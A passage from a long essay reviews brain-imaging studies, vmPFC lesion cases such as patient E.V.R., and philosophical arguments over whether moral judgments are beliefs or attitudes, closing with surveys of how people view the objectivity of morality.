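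Moral and financial value may be a similar case. In *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2022) objected that the expected number of lives saved is the same for everyone, so a brain region whose activity tracks that number does not necessarily represent what a particular person cares about. They scanned 25 students in Zurich on two tasks with the same structure. In the financial task, people chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the moral task, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support so that the patient's organs could save one to ten other people. The patient's criminal record ranged from none to serial killing.

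The researchers described both kinds of choice with formulas of the same form. The value of the delayed money is L ÷ (1 + K × T), where L is the amount, T is how long the delay felt to the person and K is how steeply they discount for waiting. The value of saving the group is H ÷ (1 + K × D), where H is the number of lives, D is how much the person thinks the patient deserves protection and K is a separate discount rate. If K is 0.1 and D is 20, saving six people has a value of 6 ÷ 3, or two. Both formulas fit people's choices very well. People's discount rates for money did not correlate with their rates for lives (−0.05), though 25 people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

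The value of delayed money correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. The value of saving the group correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate, the right anterior insula and the parietal lobe. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, the posterior cingulate and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex rose with the value of sparing the patient. In a conjunction analysis, Ugazio and colleagues found no region that represented both money and lives, and they concluded that the brain represents the value of lives and the value of money in at least partly different ways. They matched the two tasks for speed and difficulty, so a difference in ease is unlikely to explain the result.

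The evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex is reserved for money is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The paper's abstract places the financial effect in the vmPFC, but the peaks it lists are high on the medial wall, well above the region in the acceptance studies. The comparison that singles out money, as labeled, tests whether activity follows the value of money more than it follows the value of saving the group *with its sign reversed*. If a region follows both values equally, with a slope of 1 for each, reversing the sign turns the moral slope into −1. The difference is then 1 − (−1) = 2, so the region would appear specialized for money even though it responds equally to both. The remaining evidence is the conjunction analysis, which is a null result from 25 people.

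The result for the temporoparietal junction doesn't have this problem, because activity there did rise with the value of sparing the patient and no region showed the reverse pattern for money. But only the task about the coma patient, not the one about francs, involves thinking about another person. Ugazio and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference between the tasks matters.

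Different types of moral concern can also produce distinct patterns of brain activity. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, had 64 people judge short descriptions of wrongdoing. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. Violations of every type activated theory of mind regions more than breaches of convention did, but pattern analysis could still distinguish the types by differences spread across the cortex. Participants' political leanings also affected their brain activity.

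This result is a reason for caution about treating a difference in activity pattern as a difference in kind. A classifier can tell judgments that cruelty is wrong from judgments that disloyalty is wrong, but that doesn't make one a belief and the other a preference. Patterns differ when people read about different topics. Theriault and colleagues found that the dmPFC distinguishes morals from facts. This shows that the region carries some information about which is which, but that information might reflect only the topic.

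### Cross-decoding facts and morals

Training a classifier on factual statements and testing it on moral ones, much as Woo and colleagues swapped classifiers, avoids this difficulty because it tests whether anything carries over despite the change of topic. None of the acceptance studies described so far includes this test. Douglas and colleagues came closest, but they merged ethics with the other categories before training.

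A success would need careful reading, since anything that goes with "true" for both kinds of statement could carry over, including confidence, speed and the movement of a finger. Random button positions, which Bruns and colleagues used, deal with the finger. Adding preferences to the test material would help with the rest:

| Classifier trained on facts works for morals | Works for preferences | Likely reading |
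|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Facts and morals share a code that liking does not use |
| Yes | Yes | A general code for agreement, confidence, ease or value |
| No | Yes | Morals differ from both, or the moral data are too noisy |
| No | No | The code is specific to facts, or the data are too noisy |

Only the first row would favor the view that accepting a moral claim is more like believing a fact than like liking something. The valuation and confidence accounts predict the second row. A failure would mean little unless a classifier trained on moral claims succeeded on other moral claims from the same people, which would show that the moral data contain a detectable signal.

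It would be best to train and test a classifier within each person. In *Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence distinctively frame cognitive representations*, Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared brain scans of 68 people making moral choices. People with similar views on harming some to help others represented the features of a choice more similarly than people with dissimilar views did, whether or not their choices matched. A classifier trained on one person's brain might therefore fail on another's because their moral outlooks differ, and that failure would not be evidence about whether either of them holds moral beliefs.

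The number of statements matters too. The 2008 experiment had about 28 usable ethical statements per person, so the accuracy of a classifier at chance would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points around 50 percent. Averaged over 14 people, the standard error is still about 2.5 points, so a true accuracy of 55 percent would be only two standard errors above chance. Using about 110 ethical statements per person would halve the standard error, but it would require a much longer scan or fewer of the other categories.

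## Evidence from damage to the medial prefrontal cortex

A scan can show that the vmPFC signal is higher when people accept a statement, but not that accepting a statement depends on the vmPFC. Studying people who have lost part of the region to injury or disease can help test whether it does. If they accept and reject statements much as other people do, vmPFC activity may accompany these judgments without producing them.

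Brain injuries are far less precise than ablation in a language model. Damage limited to the vmPFC is rare, so studies are small. A burst blood vessel or a tumor destroys whatever tissue is nearby and can cut the fibers between intact regions, so two patients in the same group may have lost different abilities. Researchers also tend to test people months or years after the injury, when other regions may have taken over some of its functions, so normal judgment in a patient doesn't prove that the vmPFC plays no part in healthy people's judgment.

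If patients struggled with moral questions but not factual ones, the reason might be that the moral questions were harder. Better evidence would be a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs moral but not factual judgment, and damage to another area does the reverse.

### Belief in misleading advertisements

*A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (Asp, Manzel and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence on factual claims. The study compared 18 people with vmPFC damage, 21 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and ten healthy people. Everyone read a booklet of advertisements based on ones that the US Federal Trade Commission had ruled misleading. One praised the "American Quality" of luggage that came from Mexico.

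Six of the ads counted toward the results. Three of these ended with a disclaimer that rebutted the misleading claim. For example, an ad for a natural pain reliever promised relief without the side effects of ordinary painkillers, then noted that the product could cause nausea. After reading, participants had to rely on memory to mark what they believed on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant full belief in the misleading claim and 7 meant full disbelief. The average scores were:

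| Group | Ads without a disclaimer | Ads with a disclaimer | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 3.24 | 4.54 | 3.89 |
| Damage elsewhere | 4.86 | 5.64 | 5.25 |
| No brain damage | 4.83 | 5.37 | 5.10 |

Patients with vmPFC damage were more credulous than the other two groups about both kinds of ad, although the disclaimers affected all three groups to a statistically similar degree. The two patient groups had similar scores for intelligence, memory and reading. The vmPFC injuries were on average more than twice as large as the other patients' injuries, but the difference in credulity remained after the researchers controlled for size.

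The vmPFC patients' overall average of 3.89 is close to the midpoint of the scale, so as a group they were nearer to undecided than to convinced. The researchers scored no truthful ads, so it is unclear whether the patients had become worse at telling false claims from true ones or readier to accept any claim.

Asp and Daniel Tranel had already proposed an explanation called false tagging theory. It builds on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's version of Spinoza's idea about belief, in which a person who reads that some luggage is American-made believes it at first. The person then compares the claim with other knowledge. If they conflict, the prefrontal cortex attaches a "false tag" to the claim, a kind of negative feeling that produces doubt. The theory gives the vmPFC the main role in tagging, though other prefrontal areas may contribute. Asp and colleagues compare the vmPFC to a hockey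 goalie and ideas to shots. Any shot the goalie misses becomes a belief that the person may act on.

The result counts against the simplest interpretation of the scans, that vmPFC activity produces acceptance of a statement. If it did, patients with a badly damaged vmPFC should believe less than other people, but they believed more.

False tagging theory doesn't fit the scans easily either. If the vmPFC produced doubt, we would expect more signal there when people reject a statement than when they accept one, but the Harris and Mannheim experiments found less. A difference in location is unlikely to explain this mismatch, because the patients' injuries overlapped most in the front half of the gyrus rectus, and the 2008 scans found part of the acceptance effect in the same gyrus.

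At least two explanations could reconcile the findings. A falling signal in the vmPFC doesn't reliably mean less neural activity, so the larger drop for rejected statements might accompany the process of rejecting them. Alternatively, the vmPFC might register how well a statement fits with what a person already knows or values, with a weak response prompting rejection. Healthy people would then show more signal for accepted statements, while patients without the response would lack the prompt to reject. Both explanations are guesses that neither the scans nor the advertising study could test.

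Patients with vmPFC damage can also be stubborn, which seems to contradict the theory that the damage makes them credulous. Asp and colleagues suggest that patients don't doubt whichever idea comes to them first, so they believe an advertisement but also cling to an opinion of their own. The advertising study tested only whether patients believe advertisements. The explanation for their stubbornness needs its own experiment, because a theory that allows for both credulity and stubbornness is otherwise hard to refute.

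### Which moral dilemmas change

The best-known lesion study of moral judgment found that vmPFC damage changed only some judgments. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six people who had suffered this damage on both sides of the brain as adults. Four had had a burst aneurysm, and two had had a tumor removed. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. All six had weak sweating responses to emotionally charged pictures, and five had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The comparison groups were 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain and 12 healthy people.

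Participants read 50 scenarios, each ending with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen did not involve a moral choice. Eleven were "impersonal" moral scenarios, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people toward one. The other 21 were "personal" moral scenarios, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much as others did, but they said yes to the personal ones more often. The researchers then split the personal scenarios by how much the comparison groups agreed about them:

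| Personal scenarios | Example | Patients compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| 8 low-conflict | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused, like almost everyone else |
| 13 high-conflict | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | More likely to say yes in every scenario |

In the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.70 times those of healthy people. If healthy people said yes 20 percent of the time, the patients would say yes about 54 percent of the time.

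The two groups of scenarios were equally emotional, so blunted emotion can't be the whole explanation. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients still knew explicit rules against harming people and in favor of doing the most good. When these rules conflict, most people's horror at the act helps them decide, but the patients lacked that reaction. The rules don't conflict in the case of abandoning a baby for convenience, so the patients could judge it by the rules alone.

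The lack of change in the low-conflict scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose healthy people would say yes to such scenarios 1 percent of the time. Even if damage multiplied the odds by 4.70, we would expect six patients answering eight scenarios each to say yes only about twice in 48 answers, and by chance they might well never say yes.

The high-conflict result has held up better. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* criticizes the choice of dilemmas but notes that Koenigs and colleagues still found a significant difference when they reanalyzed their data using only suitable dilemmas. It also argues that this pattern of answers doesn't show that the patients believe in utilitarianism as a theory.

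Damage outside the medial prefrontal cortex can also change answers to moral dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and showed more emotional arousal. Answers to dilemmas therefore seem to depend on several processes, and could depend partly on how vividly a person imagines the scene.

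The study by Koenigs and colleagues also asked people what they would do, which is different from asking whether they accept a moral claim. A person can answer yes to "Would you smother the baby?" and still think it would be wrong. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* describes research that tested moral judgment more directly. In it, vmPFC patients judged actions mostly by their outcomes and gave too little weight to intentions. For example, they may blame someone who tries and fails to poison a friend less than other people would. These patients still make moral judgments, but they weigh outcomes and intentions differently.

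### A patient who knew what was right

The patient E.V.R. raised a different question, whether a person can keep moral knowledge but lose its influence on behavior. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) describes him as probably the best-documented patient of his kind, a successful professional before he developed a tumor near the underside of the frontal lobes. *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (Jasser, 2017) recounts that afterward he needed two hours to get ready for work, spent some days entirely on shaving and washing his hair, and could not hold a job.

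E.V.R.'s answers to moral questions remained sensible. Fileva and Tresan, in *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, quote an early report in which researchers asked him about a man who stole food for his starving children. E.V.R. said this was wrong, that "it's a matter of principle," and that the man should have begged or asked for food instead. He answered without hesitation.

Saver and Damasio (1991) studied this contrast in E.V.R. in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*. He could think of many solutions to social problems, but added, "I still would not know what to do." In the Heinz dilemma, a man must either steal an overpriced drug or let his wife die of cancer. E.V.R. was reluctant to choose, and the researchers had to press him for an answer.

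Damasio argues that E.V.R. could still reason but could no longer use emotional signals to narrow his options. In a laboratory, someone else lists a few options in words, but in daily life he faced countless options, and none felt better or worse to him than the others.

Such damage can impair some social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients with vmPFC damage were worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. A patient may know that humiliating someone is wrong but not notice when someone feels humiliated.

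### Moral judgment without motivation

Cases like E.V.R.'s matter to philosophers because of a well-known argument for non-cognitivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* sets it out as follows:

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an action right is motivated to some extent to act accordingly.
2. Beliefs alone do not motivate people.
3. Therefore, moral judgments are not beliefs.

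The first premise is called motivational internalism. Externalists reject it. They hold that people who judge an action right usually want to do it, but only because of something else about them, such as a desire to be good. If some people sincerely make moral judgments without being at all motivated to act on them, the first premise is false and the argument fails. Non-cognitivism could still be true, but one of the main arguments for it would be gone.

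*Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (Roskies, 2003) argues that patients with vmPFC damage are "walking counterexamples" to internalism. They reason about morality normally and make the same moral claims as other people, but fail to act on those claims. Roskies took their missing skin responses to emotional pictures as evidence that they also lacked motivation.

Internalists can reply that their view covers only people who are practically rational, which these patients may not be. Roskies anticipated this reply and answered that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the revised view is true by definition and we learn nothing special about morality from it.

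Michael Cholbi responded in 2006 by questioning whether the patients have moral beliefs at all. He accepted that they understand moral concepts, reason well and are not trying to deceive anyone. But he argued that a person can reason from a claim without believing it, as an atheist can when working out what follows from a religious doctrine. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that such reasoning can't explain the patients' answers to direct questions. Someone who accepts "If enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong" can't use it to say whether selling people is wrong without also accepting that enslaving them is wrong.

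Cholbi also argued that belief shows in behavior as well as in words. Roskies answered that this argument either assumes the point in dispute, that moral belief requires motivation, or allows for exceptions, and the patients may be among them.

Cholbi's third argument was that patients who can't tell what other people believe can't reliably report their own beliefs. Roskies pointed out that vmPFC patients pass standard tests of understanding false beliefs. They fail tests about social blunders, which also require understanding how someone feels.

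Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defended internalism in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. According to Roskies, they argued that the patients may lack moral concepts, may use "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, or may be motivated after all. E.V.R.'s talk of principle sounds like his own opinion, but he could sound much the same if he were fluently reporting what society thinks.

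The most serious problem for Roskies is that the patients may be motivated, since internalism requires only *some* motivation. If a patient judges that he should keep a promise and feels a faint pull to keep it, he isn't a counterexample, even if he then does something more enjoyable instead. Skin responses to disturbing pictures measure arousal, so they don't show whether a particular judgment motivates a person. In *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017), Leary argues that the patients make weaker judgments about what they ought to do, so their motivation is also weaker and is outweighed by desires for immediate rewards.

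Researchers ask patients about hypothetical people, then compare the answers with how the patients run their own lives. This comparison doesn't show that E.V.R. judged an action of his own to be wrong and did it anyway. Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett argued in 2010 that such patients can judge what people in general should do but have trouble turning this into judgments about themselves. Fileva and Tresan replied that the main example, E.V.R.'s prolonged deliberation over restaurants, isn't a moral one, and that he also hesitated when choosing for Heinz. They added that other vmPFC patients do answer moral dilemmas about their own actions.

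Jasser raises a different doubt, about whether the failure is specifically moral. In a gambling game, people with vmPFC damage keep choosing from decks of cards that offer large rewards but even larger penalties, while other players learn to avoid those decks. The patients harm their own interests as well as other people's, so they may have trouble acting on any judgment about what to do. Such a general problem would still count against an internalist who thinks that every such judgment motivates, but it doesn't show that moral judgments in particular fail to motivate.

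Roskies conceded in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive because researchers had not yet done the best-designed tests. Kennett and Fine argue in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?* that the existing evidence doesn't undermine internalism. Many philosophers would also say that no patient could refute internalism, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. But this implies that an unmotivated patient who calls theft wrong and gives good reasons is not really judging it wrong.

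Roskies offers a plausible alternative, that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, and that it also connects moral thoughts to the systems that produce emotion and action. This would explain why people who suffer the damage in early childhood fail to learn moral concepts, while those injured as adults can still explain what is wrong with stealing. It would also make moral judgments look more like beliefs, since they could survive the loss of motivation. But the existing data show at most that the connection is weakened in these patients, not lost.

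### Whether damage separates moral from factual judgment

So far, studies of vmPFC damage have not separated moral judgment from factual judgment. Patients believed misleading advertisements too readily, and they gave unusual answers to some moral dilemmas but normal answers to others. These tasks differed in more than subject. The advertisements made unfamiliar claims that patients had to decide whether to trust, while the dilemmas asked patients what they would do. The questions E.V.R. answered about theft and duty drew on rules he had learned long before his illness. A patient might well reject a familiar falsehood such as "Eagles are common pets" as easily as he rejects theft.

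None of these studies asked the same patients to accept or reject matched factual and moral statements. A useful test would include unfamiliar claims of both kinds, some that most people accept on reflection and some that they reject, such as that a vitamin drink prevents colds or that a landlord may open a tenant's mail when the rent is late. If patients accepted both kinds too readily, the vmPFC would probably contribute to doubt in general, as false tagging theory predicts. If they accepted only the factual claims too readily, and the two sets were equally difficult for healthy people, rejecting moral claims would seem to depend on something else. The claims that most people accept would show whether patients had lost the ability to tell good claims from bad ones or had just started agreeing with everything.

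The same experiment could test motivation more directly than anyone has in this dispute. Researchers could ask patients whether they themselves ought to return an accidental overpayment, and how sure they are, then overpay them at the end of the session. Varying the amount would show whether the judgment motivates them at all, since even a weak motive should sometimes be enough to make them return a dollar.

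## What the human findings show about whether moral judgments are beliefs

Scans and patient studies show what happens when people make moral judgments, but deciding whether those judgments are beliefs takes a further argument. The imaging results have inspired two such arguments, with opposite conclusions.

### From a shared brain system to a weaker fact/value divide

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), Harris argues that science can determine human values. He rejects the view, usually credited to David Hume, that no description of how the world is can tell people how they ought to behave. He gives three reasons for calling the divide between facts and values illusory. Anything people can learn about well-being must come down to facts about brains and their surroundings, science itself depends on values such as respect for evidence, and the brain seems to have a common system for judging truth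 and falsity in both domains.

Only the claim about a common system draws on his 2008 experiment. As numbered steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Accepting an ethical statement and accepting a factual one produce similar activity in the medial prefrontal cortex.
2. So the brain uses one system to judge truth and falsity in both domains.
3. So judging that cruelty is wrong is the same kind of mental state as judging that the sun is a star, namely a belief.
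4. If the two judgments are the same kind of state, the divide between facts and values is weaker than philosophers have supposed.

Step 1 rests on a small ethical comparison that nobody has repeated. Step 2 is a reverse inference, and the shared activity might reflect confidence or ease instead of truth.

Step 3 also has a problem, because similarity is symmetric. In 2008 Harris and colleagues suggested that the final acceptance of any statement relies on "more primitive, hedonic processing", and that false statements might disgust people. If they were right, a cognitivist can say that moral judgment resembles factual belief, and a non-cognitivist can reply that accepting a fact resembles liking something. Settling this would require knowing what distinguishes believing from wanting in the brain. Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking*, lists that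 among the basic questions he and his collaborators have only begun to pursue.

Greene also argues that nothing in the brain is dedicated to moral thinking. Regions that weigh risk against reward, or track who believes what, seem to do the same thing when the subject is moral. He compares morality to the category of vehicles. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower than a sailboat, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they do. If Greene is right, we should expect some overlap between moral and non-moral judgment on any theory, so finding it does little to support one theory over another.

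The best-known reply, from a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, concerns step 4. The reviewer asked whether Harris would conclude that the distinction between addition and multiplication is illusory if the same brain regions were active during both. Comparing two judgments requires looking at the judgments themselves. The reviewer also noticed that Harris's wording softens when he turns to the details, where he asks how anyone can say that scientific and ethical judgments have "nothing in common". The traditional claim is only that statements about facts can't justify statements about values.

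This objection succeeds even if every moral judgment is a belief. "The train leaves at nine" and "Copper conducts electricity" are both factual beliefs, but neither is a reason to accept the other. Someone who concludes "I ought to be kind to my sister" from "My sister is a close relative" needs the further premise that people ought to be kind to close relatives. Learning that all three judgments are beliefs, and that accepting each one raises the signal in the same patch of cortex, would not supply that premise. Step 4 wrongly places Hume's gap between kinds of mental state rather than between the contents of judgments.

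A weaker version of step 3 is still defensible. If a larger experiment found the same acceptance effect for moral and factual statements after controlling for confidence and ease, that would be some evidence that people accept moral claims the same way they accept other claims. It would count mainly against Ayer's view.

Harris has another argument for step 3 that doesn't rely on brain imaging. He says that someone who believes that water contains hydrogen, like someone who believes that cruelty is wrong, thinks they have accepted this for good reasons and that anyone in a similar position should agree, so neither is expressing a "mere preference". This distinguishes moral judgments from tastes, such as a liking for chocolate, but it doesn't show that they are beliefs rather than attitudes, because an attitude can also come with a demand for agreement. Charles Stevenson, a non-cognitivist,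 took "This is wrong" to mean roughly "I disapprove of this; do so as well."

The rest of the book doesn't depend on the scans. Harris says his case needs only two assumptions, that some people have better lives than others and that these differences relate in some lawful way to states of the brain and the world. Critics reply that these assumptions don't establish that morality is about well-being, and the New York Review of Books pointed out that no experiment produced that claim. Pandaemonium's *Morality on the Brain* (2011) makes a related point with an experiment on trust. One player could hand money to another, the experimenter tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. The hormone oxytocin made the first player hand over more but didn't affect how much the second gave back. Calling this an improvement assumes that more trust is good, but an authoritarian government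 would also like its citizens to be trusting. *Can Science Determine Moral Values* (Kaufman, 2012) concludes that such a science of morality is unlikely to succeed.

### From preference-like activity to subjective morality

The opposite argument starts from the finding that moral claims and preferences both produce more medial prefrontal activity than facts do:

1. Moral claims and preferences share brain activity that facts lack.
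2. So people process moral claims as they process preferences.
3. Preferences are subjective.
4. So moral claims are subjective, or moral judgments are not beliefs.

Theriault and Young stop before step 4. They dispute the psychological claim that people treat morality as a distinct and objective category, and they accept that people often experience moral demands as coming from outside themselves. But a reader could easily make the mistake of taking "neurally, morals are like preferences" as support for non-cognitivism.

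It breaks between steps 1 and 2. A mental state has a kind, such as belief or desire, and it has a content, which is what the state is about. Either kind can be about somebody's mind:

| | About a mind | Not about a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Believing that Ann is lonely | Believing that tea contains caffeine |
| Desire | Wanting Ann to cheer up | Wanting a cup of tea |

Cognitivists and non-cognitivists disagree about which row moral judgments belong in, but activity in the theory of mind network mainly separates the columns. For example, researchers find the network using false-belief stories, and to follow one, a reader has to form true beliefs about what the character thinks. Strong activity in the network is therefore normal when a person believes something.

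Some of the preferences may not belong in the bottom row. A person who agrees that rock music is pleasing to the ear might be expressing enjoyment or reporting it, and a report of one's own enjoyment states a belief that could be mistaken.

Step 4 has the same fault as the last step of Harris's argument. Even if moral judgments were attitudes, that would be a fact about the people who make them, and showing that nothing is really right or wrong would take further argument.

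### What each theory predicts

Hybrid views hold that a moral judgment involves both a belief and an attitude. Philosophers often explain the idea with words such as "cur". Someone who calls a dog a cur describes it as a mongrel and also expresses contempt for it. On a hybrid view, someone who calls an act wrong similarly describes the act and expresses an attitude toward it.

None of these theories mentions the temporoparietal junction. To predict brain activity from one of them, a researcher has to add an assumption, for instance that accepting any belief raises the vmPFC signal, or that having an attitude activates the dmPFC. For each theory, the table uses the assumption that suits it best. "Allowed" means that the finding is compatible with the theory, but the theory gave no reason to expect it.

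| Finding | Cognitivism | Non-cognitivism | Hybrid views |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC signal is higher for accepted than for rejected statements, apparently in ethics as in arithmetic | Predicted | Allowed | Predicted |
| dmPFC is more active for morals and preferences than for facts | Allowed | Predicted | Predicted |
| Patients with vmPFC damage call theft wrong but manage their own lives badly | Allowed | Not expected, if they have lost all moral motivation | Depends on whether the attitude is essential |
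| Temporoparietal junction is more active for morals than for preferences (no theory predicts this) | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Theory of mind activity is lower for moral claims that people find more fact-like (no theory predicts this) | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

Hybrid views fit the first two rows well, but partly because a theory with two ingredients can match almost any resemblance. They fit the temporoparietal junction result less well, because activity there was higher for morals than for either facts or preferences, and a blend of believing and preferring should fall between the two. A hybrid theorist could say that the two ingredients add up instead, but that would fit any result in which activity is highest for morals.

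The theory that all moral judgments are beliefs does not explain why some produce more activity than others, and neither does the theory that all are attitudes.

Even the rows on which the theories differ provide only weak evidence for either one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cognitivist would give similar acceptance effects for facts and morals a 90 percent chance, and a non-cognitivist would give them 60 percent, since pressing "true" could involve much the same process for an attitude as for a belief. Finding the effects multiplies the odds of cognitivism by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which would move someone from 50 percent to 60. If the dmPFC finding had a 60 percent chance under cognitivism and a 90 percent chance under non-cognitivism, it would move that person back to 50.

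Behavioral evidence might persuade people more than neural evidence. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, argue that psychological evidence matters more than neural evidence for whether moral judgments are reliable. The same seems true for whether they are beliefs. Philosophers usually identify beliefs by how they respond to evidence and combine with other beliefs, and experimenters can test both by giving people reasons and seeing what they conclude.

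### Connecting theories of motivation to brain regions

In 2010 the philosophers Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols published a more systematic attempt to connect moral theory with the brain, a chapter called "Moral Motivation" in *The Moral Psychology Handbook*. According to Snow (2013), in *May You Live in Interesting Times*, they began by sketching four theories of what moves people to act morally. The theories give different accounts of, say, why someone hands in a lost wallet:

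| Theory | Why the person hands in the wallet |
|---|---|
| Instrumentalist | They already want to help people, and believe that this would help |
| Cognitivist | They believe that it is right, and this belief is enough to create the motive |
| Sentimentalist | They feel the right kind of emotion, such as sympathy |
| Personalist | They have a good character, in which knowledge, desires, emotions and habits work together |

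"Cognitivist" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in metaethics. It refers to the theory that moral beliefs motivate people without help from an earlier desire. Someone can think moral judgments are beliefs and still reject this theory.

The three philosophers then compared the theories with a general account of how the brain produces action. The account centers on the reward system, which they took to be, roughly, the brain's system for desire. According to the review of *The Moral Psychology Handbook* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this left the cognitivist theory of motivation with no plausible mechanism by which a moral belief could move someone independently of desire. They also used evidence from Parkinson's disease, Tourette syndrome and vmPFC damage. In their view, the science doesn't establish a single theory, but it fits best with theories descended from Hume or Aristotle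 and poorly with those descended from Kant.

This result bears on whether moral judgments are beliefs but doesn't settle the question. Factual beliefs don't seem to motivate people by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can judge that an antibiotic is the best cure for an infection without being moved at all. If moral beliefs are no different, the result supports one premise of the classic argument for non-cognitivism, that beliefs alone don't motivate. It has no bearing on the other premise, that moral judgments always motivate, which externalists dispute.

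Snow had doubts about the method. The philosophers admitted that their four theories were close to caricature, and they relied on textbook neuroscience because it was unlikely to change. Snow compared this to following a recipe, combining a simplified theory with a general picture of the brain to reach a verdict. She found the discussion of specific disorders much more useful. She also pointed to newer work in which people raise or lower their emotional response to a picture by thinking about it differently, which might help the cognitivist theory. If thought can generate an emotion, a belief might have more influence over motives than the textbook picture suggests.

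The label "desire" for the reward system also needs defending. *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology* (Schroeder, 2016) describes three ways philosophers have interpreted the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger that voluntary action normally requires. They have taken it to be pleasure, a reflection of how well a person's desires seem to be satisfied, or a judgment about what it is best to do. If it is a judgment, the finding that action depends on dopamine is consistent with the view that judgments move people.

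Schroeder suggests choosing between them by tracing what directly triggers the dopamine cells, instead of relying on correlations in brain images. If the triggers were mostly sweet tastes, pleasant touch and restored blood sugar, that would favor pleasure. If they were mostly the neural states that underlie judgments about reasons, that would favor judgment.

The same approach suggests a better test of whether moral judgments are beliefs. Schroeder imagines a man named Farhad who thinks it best to raise his hand and so votes to go on strike. Farhad can remember the thought two hours later, and it may remind him of the last strike or make him anxious. Whatever happened in his brain when he had the thought must have been able to cause all these effects. Nobody can yet trace a single human thought in such detail, but a researcher who could would ask whether the neural state behind "Lying is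 wrong" has the causes and effects typical of beliefs, including a tendency to change with new evidence, wherever in the brain it occurs.

Some philosophers would deny that even this could settle the question. Donald Davidson held that whether a person believes or wants something depends on which interpretation makes best sense of what they say and do. On a view like his, the same type of neural event might be a belief on one occasion and a desire on another, so shared activity would not show whether two states are of the same kind. Schroeder replies that these philosophers still accept that each particular thought has ordinary causes and effects, so facts about the brain can conflict with their claims about that thought.

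### What people think about the status of morality

In a 2008 survey, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people to classify claims about ethics, facts, conventions and tastes as true, false or a matter of opinion. They also told participants that someone else disagreed with them and asked whether one of the two had to be mistaken. People treated ethical claims almost as objectively as factual ones, and as much more objective than conventions or tastes. They treated claims about contested issues such as abortion as far less objective than claims about crimes such as robbery.

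Theriault and Young object to the statistics as well as the forced choice between answers. Goodwin and Darley used a handful of claims, including ones about robbery, discrimination and firing into a crowd, and averaged across them. If a survey has four moral claims, doubling the number of participants gives a more precise average for those four but no information about a fifth. Theriault and Young think most research in this area has the same problem, including the classic work on how children distinguish morals from conventions.

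Later surveys have tended to find less belief in objectivity. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright explained the possible answers more carefully and offered more of them, and most of their American participants' answers treated morality as not objective. In another study they reported that people mostly took moral sentences to be the kind that can be true or false, which is closer to cognitivist subjectivism than to Ayer's view. James Beebe and colleagues surveyed people in China, Poland and Ecuador in 2015 and found similar patterns in all three countries. People saw a moral claim as more objective when they felt strongly about it and when they thought their society agreed on it. Pölzler and two colleagues have since reported that people in different cultures tend to deny that morality is objective, to varying degrees.

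In 2012 Goodwin and Darley found that the more widely people thought a moral belief was shared, the more objective they took it to be. This fits the suggestion by Theriault and colleagues that a moral claim seems objective partly because everyone already agrees with it.

People's views about the status of morality are separate evidence from how they make moral judgments, because people can be wrong about how their own minds work. Many people think memory works like a video recording, but that opinion has no effect on how they store memories. Similarly, a student who has just taken a philosophy course may call all morality subjective on a questionnaire, yet think that a friend who lies to her has simply done something wrong. She might ask for his reasons and change her mind if they were good, which would look like treating her moral judgment as a belief.

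Conversely, a person may insist that moral truths are as objective as arithmetic but hold every moral view as a fixed attitude that no fact or argument could change. A non-cognitivist could accept all the survey results and say that such people misunderstand their own moral judgments.

Surveys bear more directly on the semantic question of whether moral sentences can be true or false, because a word's meaning depends largely on how people use it. If speakers in many places consistently treated "Lying is wrong" as something that could be true, philosophers who think it can't be would need to explain why speakers treat it that way. Even then, researchers would learn more by observing how people use the sentence in arguments than by asking them whether they think it can be true.

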